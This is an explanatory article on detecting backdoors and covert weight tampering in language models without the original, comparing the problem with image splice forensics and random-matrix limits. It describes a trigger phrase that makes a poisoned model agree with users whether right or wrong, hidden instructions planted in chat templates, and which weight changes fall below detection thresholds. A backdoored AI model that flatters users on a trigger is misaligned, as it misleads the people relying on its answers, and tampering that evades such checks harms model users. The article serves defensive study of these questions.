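# Detecting tampering in language models without the unmodified original

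## What tampering is, and what an analyst without the original can examine

Tampering with a language model means changing it covertly, usually so that it misbehaves under conditions the tamperer has chosen. An analyst with a copy from before the change can compare the two models weight by weight. Often no such copy is available, so the analyst has to work from the suspect model alone or find a substitute for the original.

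Suppose a small company downloads a question-answering model from a public repository. Nobody knows who runs the account that published it, and no earlier copy exists. When the staff test it, the model gives Lima as the capital of Peru and keeps that answer when the user suggests Quito. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models that pass this kind of test but start agreeing with the user, right or wrong, when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. Without the phrase, they get about 88% of the test questions right, the same as without the poisoning. The phrase is four tokens long, tokens being the units of text a model reads. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are nearly six quintillion possible four-token sequences, so the company will not find this one by trial and error.

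The *suspect model* is the downloaded model, and the *original* is that model before the suspected change. A *reference-free test* uses the suspect model without a copy of the original, though it may use other models.

### Weights and the ways to change them

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They are arranged in matrices and make up nearly all of the downloaded file. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes an input, so they exist only while it runs. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on new examples and typically changes many weights by small amounts.

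A *LoRA adapter* (short for low-rank adaptation) does the same job by training fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that for an input $x$ the model computes $Wx + BAx$. The inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share is the adapter's rank. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, counted 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. At that rank, adapting a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The publisher can ship the adapter as a separate file of a few megabytes, or add $BA$ into $W$ and ship the result. Whoever receives the merged version has only the sum, and nothing in it marks which part came from the adapter.

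A *direct weight edit* changes chosen weights without an ordinary training run. ROME and MEMIT are two published methods for doing this. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that an inspector can examine and remove a separate adapter, but an edit to the base weights may leave no detachable part.

All of these methods can install a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose, called the *trigger*. "Quartz ledger:" is an example of a trigger.

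Tamperers can alter a model's weights or the software and files around them. Microsoft, in announcing its research on a backdoor scanner, separates poisoned weights from malicious code in those surrounding files and software, where ordinary malware scanning is the first line of defence. Attackers have used the surrounding files against real users. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main host for such files, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The attackers had put hidden instructions into the chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before the model reads it. In two of the models, they had also appended a Windows program after the weights. Düzgün could find the extra bytes without an earlier copy because the file's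 header specifies where the weights end. Nothing in the file specifies what the weights should be, so changes to them are harder to detect without the original.

### Changed, harmful, and what it does

Three questions tend to run together here. Was the model changed? Was the change hidden or harmful? What does the changed model do?

Showing that a model was changed proves very little, because people publish open models largely so that others can change them. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than two million public models in March, over 113,000 of them derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the Qwen figure at 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The totals depend on what counts as a derivative, but modification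 is common by any of these counts.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of one IBM base model and found 146 over five generations. Of the eighteen models derived directly from it, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, which are copies that store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Quantization can alter almost every number in the file, even though its purpose is innocent.

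The size of a change is also a poor guide to harm. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, twice on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random seed. On eight reference prompts, the two results differed by 0.0566 in mean KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. The fine-tuning had moved the model 0.862 from its starting point. A backdoored copy of another model, Phi-2, differed from its clean version by 0.000015. These are different models, so the ratio may not hold in general, but a benign fine-tune can disturb a model's ordinary predictions thousands of times more than a backdoor does.

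Whether a change is hidden or harmful depends partly on facts outside the file, such as what the publisher disclosed. Some developers insert a secret trigger as a fingerprint, so that they can later recognise their own model. Structurally that is a backdoor, and it may hurt nobody. (Microsoft lists fingerprint triggers among those its scanner can miss.)

An analyst can sometimes get evidence of harm before knowing what the harm is. In the experiments in *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning examples shifted a model's activations in a way that a detector could recognise, while harmful text did not appear in the model's output until the poisoned share passed 7.5%. The detector did not flag benign fine-tunes, so it distinguished contaminated models from those that had merely changed. However, it does not identify the harmful behaviour, which the analyst still has to find.

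Finding the behaviour is the hardest task and yields the best evidence. Khilar's method returns a single token as its top candidate, which is "ledger" in the example above. The analyst can then try likely completions until the full phrase makes the model change its answer, which gives a kind of confirmation that a score can't.

### What the analyst may have besides the suspect

An analyst who has the exact original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The result is the *weight difference*, and every nonzero entry in it is a change. Which model counts as the original depends on how the tampering was done. If somebody edited a finished fine-tune, the original is that fine-tune. If poisoned examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data, as in Khilar's models, no clean fine-tune ever existed. The last clean state is then the *base model*, the general model from which the fine-tuning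 started, and subtracting its weights gives a weight difference that mixes the backdoor with the changes from legitimate training.

A checksum is a short string computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight will, for all practical purposes, produce a different string. An analyst who has the original's checksum can therefore detect a change without having the original. But a mismatch doesn't show where or why the files differ, and a match shows only that the file is the same as the one the expected checksum came from. As Tanveer notes, a checksum that arrives with a malicious model is no evidence that the model is safe, because the tamperer can compute it after tampering. The company in the example has no trusted checksum to compare with. A digital signature can tie a checksum to a publisher, but this helps little when the publisher is under suspicion.

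The next best reference is a close relative of the suspect model, such as its base model or another fine-tune of that base. Relatives have corresponding weight matrices, so an analyst can still subtract one from the other, but some of the difference has nothing to do with tampering. Khilar measured how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base. The two token rankings correlated at +0.78. Most of the measured effect therefore came from the base model's own structure, and an analyst who took the top-ranked tokens for a trigger would have been wrong.

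The analyst also has to know which models are related to the one being examined. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face list their parent model. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, so lineage becomes harder to trace with each generation. The analyst usually can't rely on the training data instead. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

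If the analyst finds no relative of the suspect model, an unrelated public model can serve as an *anchor*, which the analyst assumes to be clean and uses in place of the missing original. Subtracting weights no longer works, because the matrices may have different sizes. Even when the sizes match, entry 500 in one model need not correspond to entry 500 in the other. Horwitz and colleagues note that one can reorder the neurons inside a layer, which changes the raw weights but not what the network computes. The analyst therefore has to compare activations or outputs. If the anchor has the same backdoor as the suspect, the comparison would not reveal it.

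An analyst can use a population of other models to estimate how much clean models vary among themselves, which no single anchor can show. Khilar uses about five clean fine-tunes of the same base to convert each token's raw score into a standard score, the number of standard deviations by which the suspect exceeds the clean average. The method recovered nothing without this step. Unrelated models would be easier to collect than five fine-tunes of the suspect's base, but they would also vary more, which makes a small anomaly harder to see.

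At the lowest level of access, the analyst has only the suspect model. Microsoft's scanner works at this level by prompting the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make a poisoned model output fragments of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests pieces of the leaked text and ranks them by their effects, such as whether the model attends to a piece almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether its output collapses to one fixed response. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and has more trouble with open-ended ones, such as a trigger for writing insecure code. The scanner doesn't need a second model during testing, but it relies on what its developers had already learned about how clean and poisoned models behave.

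### Prediction and residual

At every level, the analyst predicts what an untampered model would look like and subtracts that prediction from what they observe. The difference is the *residual*. Image forensics uses the same method within a single photograph, where analysts can spot a pasted region because its noise differs from what they would predict from the rest of the picture.

A little algebra shows why the quality of the prediction matters so much. Let $m$ be some measurement on the suspect model, which could be a weight, a statistic of many weights, or an activation. Let $c$ be the value the same measurement would have on the original, and $p$ the analyst's prediction of $c$. Then

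$$m - p = (c - p) + (m - c).$$

The left side is the residual. On the right, $c - p$ is the error of the prediction and $m - c$ is the effect of the tampering. With the exact original, $p$ equals $c$, so the error is zero and the residual equals the effect of the tampering. For weights, this is the difference between the two models' weights. In a reference-free test the analyst sees only the sum, so a clean model can have a large residual because its history is unusual, and the residual can be small despite tampering if the effect is slight compared with the usual error.

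In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train an anchor model, possibly from another model family, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the distance between their activations, layer by layer. Where the distance is large, the suspect is computing something that the anchor did not learn from the ordinary prompts. This method depends on the trigger being absent from the training prompts. Otherwise, the anchor could learn the backdoor too, and the distance would shrink on prompts that contain the trigger.

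The *residual stream* is the vector that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes from layer to layer. Every transformer has one, whether or not it has been tampered with, and it is not a residual in the sense above. Haselhorst and colleagues use both terms. Their residual is the difference between the residual streams of two models.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

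A test needs a threshold for how large a residual must be before it flags a model. The *detection rate* is the share of tampered models that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean models that it flags. Judging a test requires both rates, since a test that flags every model also detects every tampered one.

Tanveer's scanner, which can run without the original, has detection and false positive rates that depend on what counts as an alarm. Tanveer tested it on 22 models, 5 of them backdoored and 17 clean. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is zero. If "suspicious" counts as well, both rates are 100%, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

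False positives often come from prediction error, which the analyst can sometimes correct. One version of Khilar's statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models because those two were trained with a different recipe from the clean fine-tunes used as the baseline. Rescaling every weight difference to the same overall size reduced this to 0 of 6, and the test still caught every backdoor.

Zero false alarms on six clean models is weak evidence that a scanner is reliable, and so is zero on seventeen. A scanner that flags 16% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 17 in Tanveer's set, which was also used to develop the scanner. In a repository where clean models vastly outnumber tampered ones, most of that scanner's alarms would be false.

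## How image forensics finds a splice inside a single picture

Image forensics has dealt with missing originals for more than twenty years. In July 2010 the Malaysian politician Jeffrey Wong Su En claimed that Queen Elizabeth II had knighted him, and local newspapers printed a photograph of the ceremony. The photograph was a splice, a picture with a region pasted in from somewhere else. *Digital Image Forensics*, by Redi, Taktak and Dugelay, recounts that the forger had put Wong's face into a photograph of Ross Brawn receiving the Order of the British Empire. The original photograph was available, which was enough to expose the forgery, but investigators usually have only the forged picture.

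*Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012), a chapter mainly about forgers who anticipate the detector, defines this situation precisely. It treats a picture as the output of a generation process in which a device acquires an image of a scene and software may then process it. In *passive-blind* forensics, the investigator has no influence over that process (passive) and knows nothing about it beyond what the image itself contains (blind). The alternative is active protection, such as a fragile watermark, a hidden mark embedded beforehand that breaks when anyone edits the picture. A reference-free test of a language model is also passive, but it is blind in this strict sense only if it uses no other models.

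The definition doesn't make every change a forgery. For Böhme and Kirchner an image stops being original as soon as software alters it, but it remains authentic while it still depicts the same scene to within some tolerance. Ordinary compression usually leaves a photograph authentic. Because authenticity is often too hard to prove, investigators settle for asking which process produced the image. With two candidates, $C_0$ for an untouched image and $C_1$ for a processed one, the best test compares how probable the image $I$ is under each and raises an alarm when

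$$\frac{P(I \mid C_1)}{P(I \mid C_0)} > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Nobody can write down these probabilities for photographs in general. Splice detectors get around this by estimating the untouched process from the suspect picture itself, on the assumption that most of it is untouched.

### Removing the picture and measuring what remains

In a camera, light passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters to the sensor, which records one colour per pixel. Software fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), corrects the colours and usually compresses the result as a JPEG. Each stage leaves faint patterns in the image, and a region pasted from another picture carries different ones.

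To find a spliced region, a detector first removes the visible content, either by subtracting a denoised copy from the picture or by applying a high-pass filter, which keeps only rapid changes from pixel to pixel. It then divides the residual into blocks and computes a statistic for each. It fits a model to the majority of blocks and marks any blocks that fit badly, so the rest of the picture supplies the prediction discussed in the previous section.

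The simplest statistic is the strength of the noise. In *Noiseprint*, Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018) trace its use to at least 2004, when Popescu and Farid estimated the noise variance in overlapping blocks and left a human to spot the odd ones. Pan, Zhang and Lyu take the same approach in *Exposing Image Splicing with Inconsistent Local Noise Variances*, reasoning that images from different sources tend to contain different amounts of noise.

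Suppose the noise in most of a picture has a standard deviation of 2.0 brightness levels, and a pasted patch has 3.5. If a block contains $n$ independent, normally distributed noise values with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate of $\sigma$ has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$. A block of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, so for an untouched block the error is

$$\frac{2.0}{\sqrt{2 \times 4096}} \approx 0.022.$$

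The patch differs from its surroundings by 1.5, or nearly seventy standard errors. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 2,900 such blocks, and chance alone would not produce a difference that large in any of them. Demosaicing makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other, which reduces the effective number of measurements, but even with only one independent measurement per sixteen pixels, the standard error would stay below 0.09.

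The calculation assumes that the residual contains only noise. Suppose a brick wall also leaves some texture in the residual, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the texture and noise are independent, their variances add, so an untouched block of wall has a residual standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 3.5$, the same as the pasted patch. Larger blocks don't help, because the texture is a systematic error in the prediction and doesn't average away.

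Differences in brightness can cause the same false alarm. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues explain in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* that the noise variance in raw sensor data follows $A + Bu$, where $u$ is the true brightness and $A$ and $B$ are constants. If $A = 2$ and $B = 0.05$, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.0 on a dark wall with brightness 40 and 3.5 on a bright window with brightness 205, even if nobody has tampered with the image. A detector can allow for this by comparing regions of equal brightness, but colour correction and compression distort the relation between noise and brightness before the investigator receives the file.

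Bammey and colleagues measured how much these complications reduce detection accuracy. They ran a thousand raw photographs through two simulated camera pipelines each, then combined the results so that the region inside a mask differed from the rest in a chosen trace while the picture looked the same. They scored detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the detector's map with the true mask and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing. When only the noise level differed, no tool averaged above 0.16. Some of the randomly chosen differences were presumably small, but the scores are still far lower than seventy standard errors would suggest.

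### Sensor patterns and compression grids

Manufacturing imperfections make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive than others. This *photo-response non-uniformity* (PRNU) leaves the same pattern on every picture a device takes, and a pasted region lacks it however the forgery was made. Estimating the pattern requires many other pictures from the same camera, so the test isn't blind in Böhme and Kirchner's sense. The pattern is also very weak. Chierchia, Cozzolino and colleagues note in *Guided Filtering for PRNU-Based Localization of Small-Size Image Forgeries* that a detector has to average over a fairly large window to find it, and therefore tends to miss small forgeries.

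JPEG compression leaves a faint, regular grid in a picture because it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block to frequency coefficients and rounds them. If a forger copies part of a compressed picture to a random position, its grid will line up with the surrounding grid only one time in 64. A detector called ZERO finds the grid by counting the coefficients that were rounded to zero. In tests by Bammey and colleagues, which used masks unrelated to the picture's content, ZERO averaged an MCC of 0.796 on shifted grids and exactly 0 when only the noise or the colour mosaic differed.

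Narrow detectors are accurate as long as the trace they look for survives. One that looks for disturbances in the colour mosaic scored 0.682 on pictures with shifted mosaics but only 0.133 on pictures that mixed several kinds of inconsistency. The drop was partly because JPEG compression removes the fine detail that contains mosaic traces. All of these pictures contained a forgery, so the experiment doesn't measure false positive rates.

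### Learned residuals

An investigator rarely knows which trace a forgery will disturb, so *Splicebuster* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2015) describes more than the strength of the residual. It counts how often particular combinations of neighbouring residual values occur in each part of the picture. It assumes that the parts fall into two groups, the host picture and the splice, and separates them by expectation-maximization. This procedure starts from a provisional division, uses the suspect picture itself to fit a statistical model to each group, reassigns each part to the model that fits it better, and repeats until the division settles.

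*Noiseprint* replaces Splicebuster's fixed filter with a neural network. Cozzolino and Verdoliva started from a network trained to extract noise and trained it further on small patches of photographs from 125 cameras of 70 models. This training made the network's outputs similar for two patches from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different for any other pair. Since matching patches usually show different scenes, the network does best by discarding the scene and keeping the marks of the camera's processing. The network also works on cameras it wasn't trained on, so the investigator doesn't need to know which camera took the picture.

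The two programs share their last step, so comparing them isolates the effect of the residual. Over nine datasets, Noiseprint averaged an MCC of 0.403 and Splicebuster 0.365. Noiseprint reached 0.758 on a set with large splices and uncompressed images, but only 0.292 on one of the harder sets from the US standards agency NIST. These figures overstate what an investigator could achieve, because the evaluation used the best possible threshold and flipped any map that came out inverted, and both steps require knowing the answer. Cozzolino and Verdoliva attribute most of the errors to strongly textured areas leaking into the residual, as in the brick-wall example, and also report trouble with very small images and with compression, resizing and blurring. Leakage is even worse for PRNU. The same two researchers found in *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks*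 (2018) that their learned residual located forgeries better than a PRNU-based method.

Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *TruFor* with a residual called Noiseprint++. They trained it on photographs from 1,475 camera models, edited with up to 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness or contrast, so that it would respond to a picture's editing history as well as its camera. A second network combines this residual with the visible picture and produces a map of anomalies, a map of how reliable those anomalies are, and a single score for the whole image. The researchers trained this network on collections containing more than 800,000 forged pictures with the altered regions marked. TruFor is blind in use, but it relies on far more outside knowledge than Splicebuster does.

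The extra knowledge improves detection. Guillaro and colleagues tested the methods on eight datasets at one fixed threshold, and TruFor had an average F1 of 0.696, compared with 0.329 for Noiseprint and 0.297 for Splicebuster. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are forged with the share of forged pixels that are flagged, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%.

Finding the forged region in a picture known to be forged is easier than deciding whether a picture is forged. Across seven datasets, TruFor detected 66% of forged pictures and flagged 9% of clean ones. A simpler version that scored each picture by the highest value in its anomaly map detected 97% at the same threshold, but flagged 89% of clean pictures. Every picture has a most unusual region, just as every language model has a most unusual matrix, so an outlier is weak evidence of tampering until the analyst knows how extreme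 the outliers in clean examples are.

### What recompression destroys

People often resize and compress photographs for innocent reasons, and social networks do it to every upload. Guillaro and colleagues tested the effect of resizing and compression on a thousand forged pictures. The table gives F1 at the best threshold for each picture.

| Detector | As edited | Resized | Resized and recompressed |
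|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint | 0.706 | 0.375 | 0.342 |
| Noiseprint++ alone | 0.877 | 0.666 | 0.435 |
| TruFor's network, visible picture only | 0.917 | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| TruFor, picture and residual | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.765 |

TruFor holds up best, but most of its performance in the last column was available without the separate noise residual. After recompression, adding Noiseprint++ to the visible picture raised the score by only 0.009. This makes the result less encouraging for applying residuals to weight matrices, which have no visible picture to use instead.

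Uploading a picture to a real service can harm detection just as much. On the set with large splices, TruFor's F1 at a fixed threshold was 0.930 for the original files, 0.685 after Facebook processed them and 0.465 after WhatsApp did. On another set, the same services barely changed the score. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *TGIF*, tested several leading detectors on about 75,000 AI-edited pictures and found that they also fail under stronger compression.

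Quantization, which is common among public language models, rounds weights much as JPEG rounds frequency coefficients. It may also hide tampering, depending on how large the change is compared with the rounding step, so an analyst who receives a quantized file can't assume that faint traces have survived.

### When no part of the file is untouched

Finding a splice this way assumes that most of the picture is untouched, that one process made all of the untouched part, and that the detector can separate the picture's content from the trace that process left. AI image editing can violate the first assumption. In text-guided inpainting, a user marks a region and describes what should appear there, and an image model fills it in. The software can then paste the new region back into the original photograph or save the model's whole output, in which the background looks almost the same but the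 model has regenerated every pixel.

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on pictures with pasted regions and on fully regenerated pictures. TruFor's average F1 was 0.75 on the former and 0.14 on the latter. CAT-Net, a detector built around JPEG traces, dropped from 0.89 to 0.02. These detectors depend on contrast between the altered region and its surroundings, which regeneration removes.

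These image models can alter the whole picture because they compress it into a smaller internal form, edit that, and decode all of it again. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without editing them. The resulting errors closely resembled the background changes in edited pictures, so encoding and decoding alone were enough to alter the whole image. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios*. When they used OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to make local edits for a dataset, it often changed areas outside the intended region, and they had to repair these by hand.

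Training a detector on regenerated pictures restores much of its ability. TruFor reached an F1 of 0.78 after Mareen and colleagues retrained it on them, although detectors tuned on one image generator did poorly on pictures from others. In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) designed a residual for such pictures. They trained a network to give the same output for a patch of a real photograph and a copy of it that had passed through a generator's decoder, so the network learned to ignore the trace that decoding leaves everywhere. They also trained it to separate these patches from generated ones. Replacing Noiseprint++ with their residual in TruFor raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.74 on pictures with randomly placed edits from one version of the FLUX.1 generator, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on pictures with object edits from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1.

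Full fine-tuning of a language model is the closest counterpart to regeneration, since it may change every matrix. If the tamperer poisoned the training data, no boundary in the file separates the backdoor from the legitimate changes. Merged LoRA adapters are also difficult to detect, because developers commonly attach them to the same kinds of matrix in every layer, leaving only matrices of other kinds untouched, and these make a poor comparison.

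The retraining results suggest that a detector could still learn to recognise tampering in a file where everything has changed. To build one for language models, developers would need many clean and tampered models as training examples, and producing each model takes a training run. The image results also give reason to expect failures on kinds of tampering missing from the training set.

### One camera, many layers

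In an untouched photograph, the same sensor and software produced every block, and a rule with two constants accounts for much of the variation in raw noise. A language model also comes from one training process, but its parts do different jobs. Attention matrices control how information moves between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices transform it at each position. Layers near the input also do different work from layers near the output. Two matrices can therefore have different statistics without any tampering.

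The analyst can compare only matrices that serve the same function in different layers, but a model with 32 layers has just 32 of each kind, while the 12-megapixel photograph above has about 2,900 blocks. If each layer has seven large matrices of different kinds, as in a common design, even a clean model will have seven matrices that are the most unusual of their kind.

Having more entries per matrix doesn't solve this. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, so if they behaved like independent noise, the analyst could estimate their standard deviation to within about 0.02%. At that precision, almost any difference between layers is statistically significant, even without tampering. As with the brick wall, the prediction error limits detection. Here that error comes from not knowing how much clean layers normally differ.

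### Separating content from trace

A denoiser can predict a pixel from its neighbours because they usually show the same surface, and it treats whatever it can't predict as noise. Neighbouring entries in a weight matrix have no such relation, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. A high-pass filter run across the matrix would therefore mostly measure the order in which the neurons are stored. An analyst can instead use quantities that don't depend on this order, such as the singular values, which give the strengths of the separate directions into which a matrix can be decomposed. However, these values still combine the effects of legitimate training with those of any tampering.

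Camera noise is a by-product unrelated to the scene, and a pasted face carries the noise of its own camera. A backdoor installed by fine-tuning, by contrast, is something the model has learned, stored in the same weights as its other abilities. The training method may also leave a by-product, but a benign fine-tune made by the same method would leave it too.

Noiseprint and TruFor were trained to recognise processing traces using photographs from many camera models, each of which had recorded many scenes with the same processing. Weights have no equivalent of a camera model. Developers typically fully train a given base model only once, so there is no collection of unrelated models made by the same process. The nearest thing is a set of clean fine-tunes of one base, such as Khilar's baseline. An analyst who has those is no longer working blind, and is like a PRNU investigator who has other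 pictures from the same camera.

The analogy with a spliced image fits best when somebody has directly edited a single matrix, because the rest of the file is then untouched and comes from a different computation than the edit. But the analyst still has to predict what that matrix looked like before the edit and, without the original or a related model, must rely mainly on the corresponding matrices in other layers.

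## Mathematical limits on finding a change in the weights

Image detectors base their prediction on the untouched part of the picture. An analyst who has only a suspect model's weights can instead use probability theory to ask which of two processes is more likely to have produced them, as Böhme and Kirchner do for photographs. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of weights that clean training produces, and $P_1$ the distribution that training followed by tampering produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) frames detection as a hypothesis test between the two. The null hypothesis is that the weights came from $P_0$, the alternative is that they came from $P_1$, and the analyst has a single sample, the suspect model.

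Any test raises an alarm for some set $A$ of possible weights. Its detection rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false positive rate is $P_0(A)$, so the gap between the two rates can never exceed

$$\max_A \,\bigl[P_1(A) - P_0(A)\bigr],$$

which statisticians call the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.1, a test that flags 5% of clean models can catch at most 15% of tampered ones, whatever it computes.

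This limit applies even to an analyst with unlimited computing power. Real analysts can also fail because the computation would take too long. For example, an encrypted file and a file of random bits come from very different distributions, since a short key turns the encrypted file into readable text, but without the key nobody is supposed to be able to tell them apart in a reasonable time. The strongest results on hidden backdoors concern this second, computational limit.

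A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows $P_0$ for a trained model. The weights depend on the training data, its order, the random starting point and a very long series of updates, and Eggen and colleagues call a mathematical description of the resulting distribution an open problem. $P_0$ can't be estimated from examples either, because a base model that was trained once gives only one draw from a distribution over billions of numbers. A handful of clean fine-tunes like Khilar's can show how much a single score varies, but not the whole distribution. $P_0$ should also cover every legitimate fine-tune and quantization, and $P_1$ depends on what the tamperer did.

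$P_0$ is known exactly only for matrices of independent random numbers. Networks usually start training from such matrices, and we can calculate how large a change to one must be before it can be detected.

### When a change shows in a random matrix

The simplest change to a weight matrix $W$ is a rank-one change, which turns it into $W + \theta uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors and $\theta$ is the strength of the change. A ROME edit has this form, and a LoRA adapter of rank 16 is a sum of sixteen such terms.

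Let $W$ be an $n \times n$ matrix of independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $s = \sigma\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$, the singular values of $W$ fill the range from 0 to $2s$, and $2s$ is called the noise edge. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has $s = 0.02 \times 64 = 1.28$, so its noise edge is at 2.56.

Now suppose the changed matrix has a singular value $\lambda$ above the edge, with left and right singular vectors $a$ and $b$. By the definition of a singular value,

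$$Wb + \theta\,(v\cdot b)\,u = \lambda a, \qquad W^{\top}a + \theta\,(u\cdot a)\,v = \lambda b.$$

One can solve these two equations for $a$ and $b$, then take the dot product of $a$ with $u$ and of $b$ with $v$. If $u$ and $v$ have no relation to $W$, the terms that mix them average out to almost nothing, which leaves

$$u\cdot a = \theta\,\varphi(\lambda)\,(v\cdot b), \qquad v\cdot b = \theta\,\varphi(\lambda)\,(u\cdot a), \qquad \varphi(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2 - w_i^2},$$

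where the $w_i$ are the singular values of $W$. Both equations can hold only if $\theta\,\varphi(\lambda) = 1$. A new singular value therefore appears where $\varphi(\lambda)$ equals $1/\theta$, if there is such a place.

Above the edge, $\varphi$ falls steadily towards zero as $\lambda$ grows, so it is largest at the edge itself. A weak change has a large $1/\theta$, and if $1/\theta$ is larger than $\varphi$ ever gets, no new singular value appears. For a random matrix the sum works out to

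$$\varphi(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda - \sqrt{\lambda^2 - 4s^2}}{2s^2},$$

which equals $1/s$ at the edge. The change shows only if $\theta > s$, and solving for $\lambda$ then gives

$$\lambda = \theta + \frac{s^2}{\theta}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 1.28, half the noise edge. A change weaker than this leaves the top singular value at about 2.56, the same as with no change. A change of strength 1.5 raises it only to 2.59. A change of strength 2.56 raises it to $2.56 + 1.6384/2.56 = 3.2$, which an analyst could not miss, because chance moves the noise edge by only a few thousandths in a matrix this large.

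This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) shows such a transition in the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from random data. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves a version for rectangular matrices and also covers the singular vectors. In the square example, the squared cosine between $u$ and the top left singular vector is $1 - s^2/\theta^2$. This is zero at the threshold and 0.75 at strength 2.56, so an analyst who detects the change recovers its direction only approximately.

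An analyst can also run the calculation backwards, inferring a strength of 2.56 from an observed singular value of 3.2 and a known noise level. *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values Under Random Data Contamination* (2017) gives the general formula. If the noise level is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the suspect matrix. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) recommend keeping only singular values above $2.309\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$ when $\sigma$ is known, or above 2.858 times the median singular value when it is unknown. In the example the cut-off is about 2.96, noticeably higher than the noise edge, because they chose it to reconstruct the added part as well as possible, not to detect it. A singular value of 2.8 can prove that something was added but be too noisy to be worth keeping in the reconstruction.

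For a random matrix, there is a very sensitive test that doesn't need the original. A change of strength 1.28, spread evenly over the matrix, alters each entry by about 0.0003. This is a sixty-fourth of the entries' standard deviation, which is too small to find by inspecting individual entries.

The threshold applies to only one statistic, and other statistics have different limits. If the tamperer puts the whole change of strength 1.28 into a single entry, the singular values barely change, but the entry is 64 standard deviations from the mean, and anyone who sorts the entries will find it. Changes between these extremes, concentrated on a few dozen unknown rows or columns, can be much harder to find, and one of the undetectability results below depends on them.

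### Why trained matrices break the calculation

Training stores much of what a model learns by giving its matrices many large singular values. Eggen and colleagues point out that a value beyond the random-matrix edge could therefore be a learned feature or a planted one, and that there is no general way to tell which. In the attention output matrices of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, the largest singular value is about 3.7 times the size of the bulk. A learned singular value that far out in the example matrix would be about 9.5, and the tamperer's 3.2 would rank somewhere below it.

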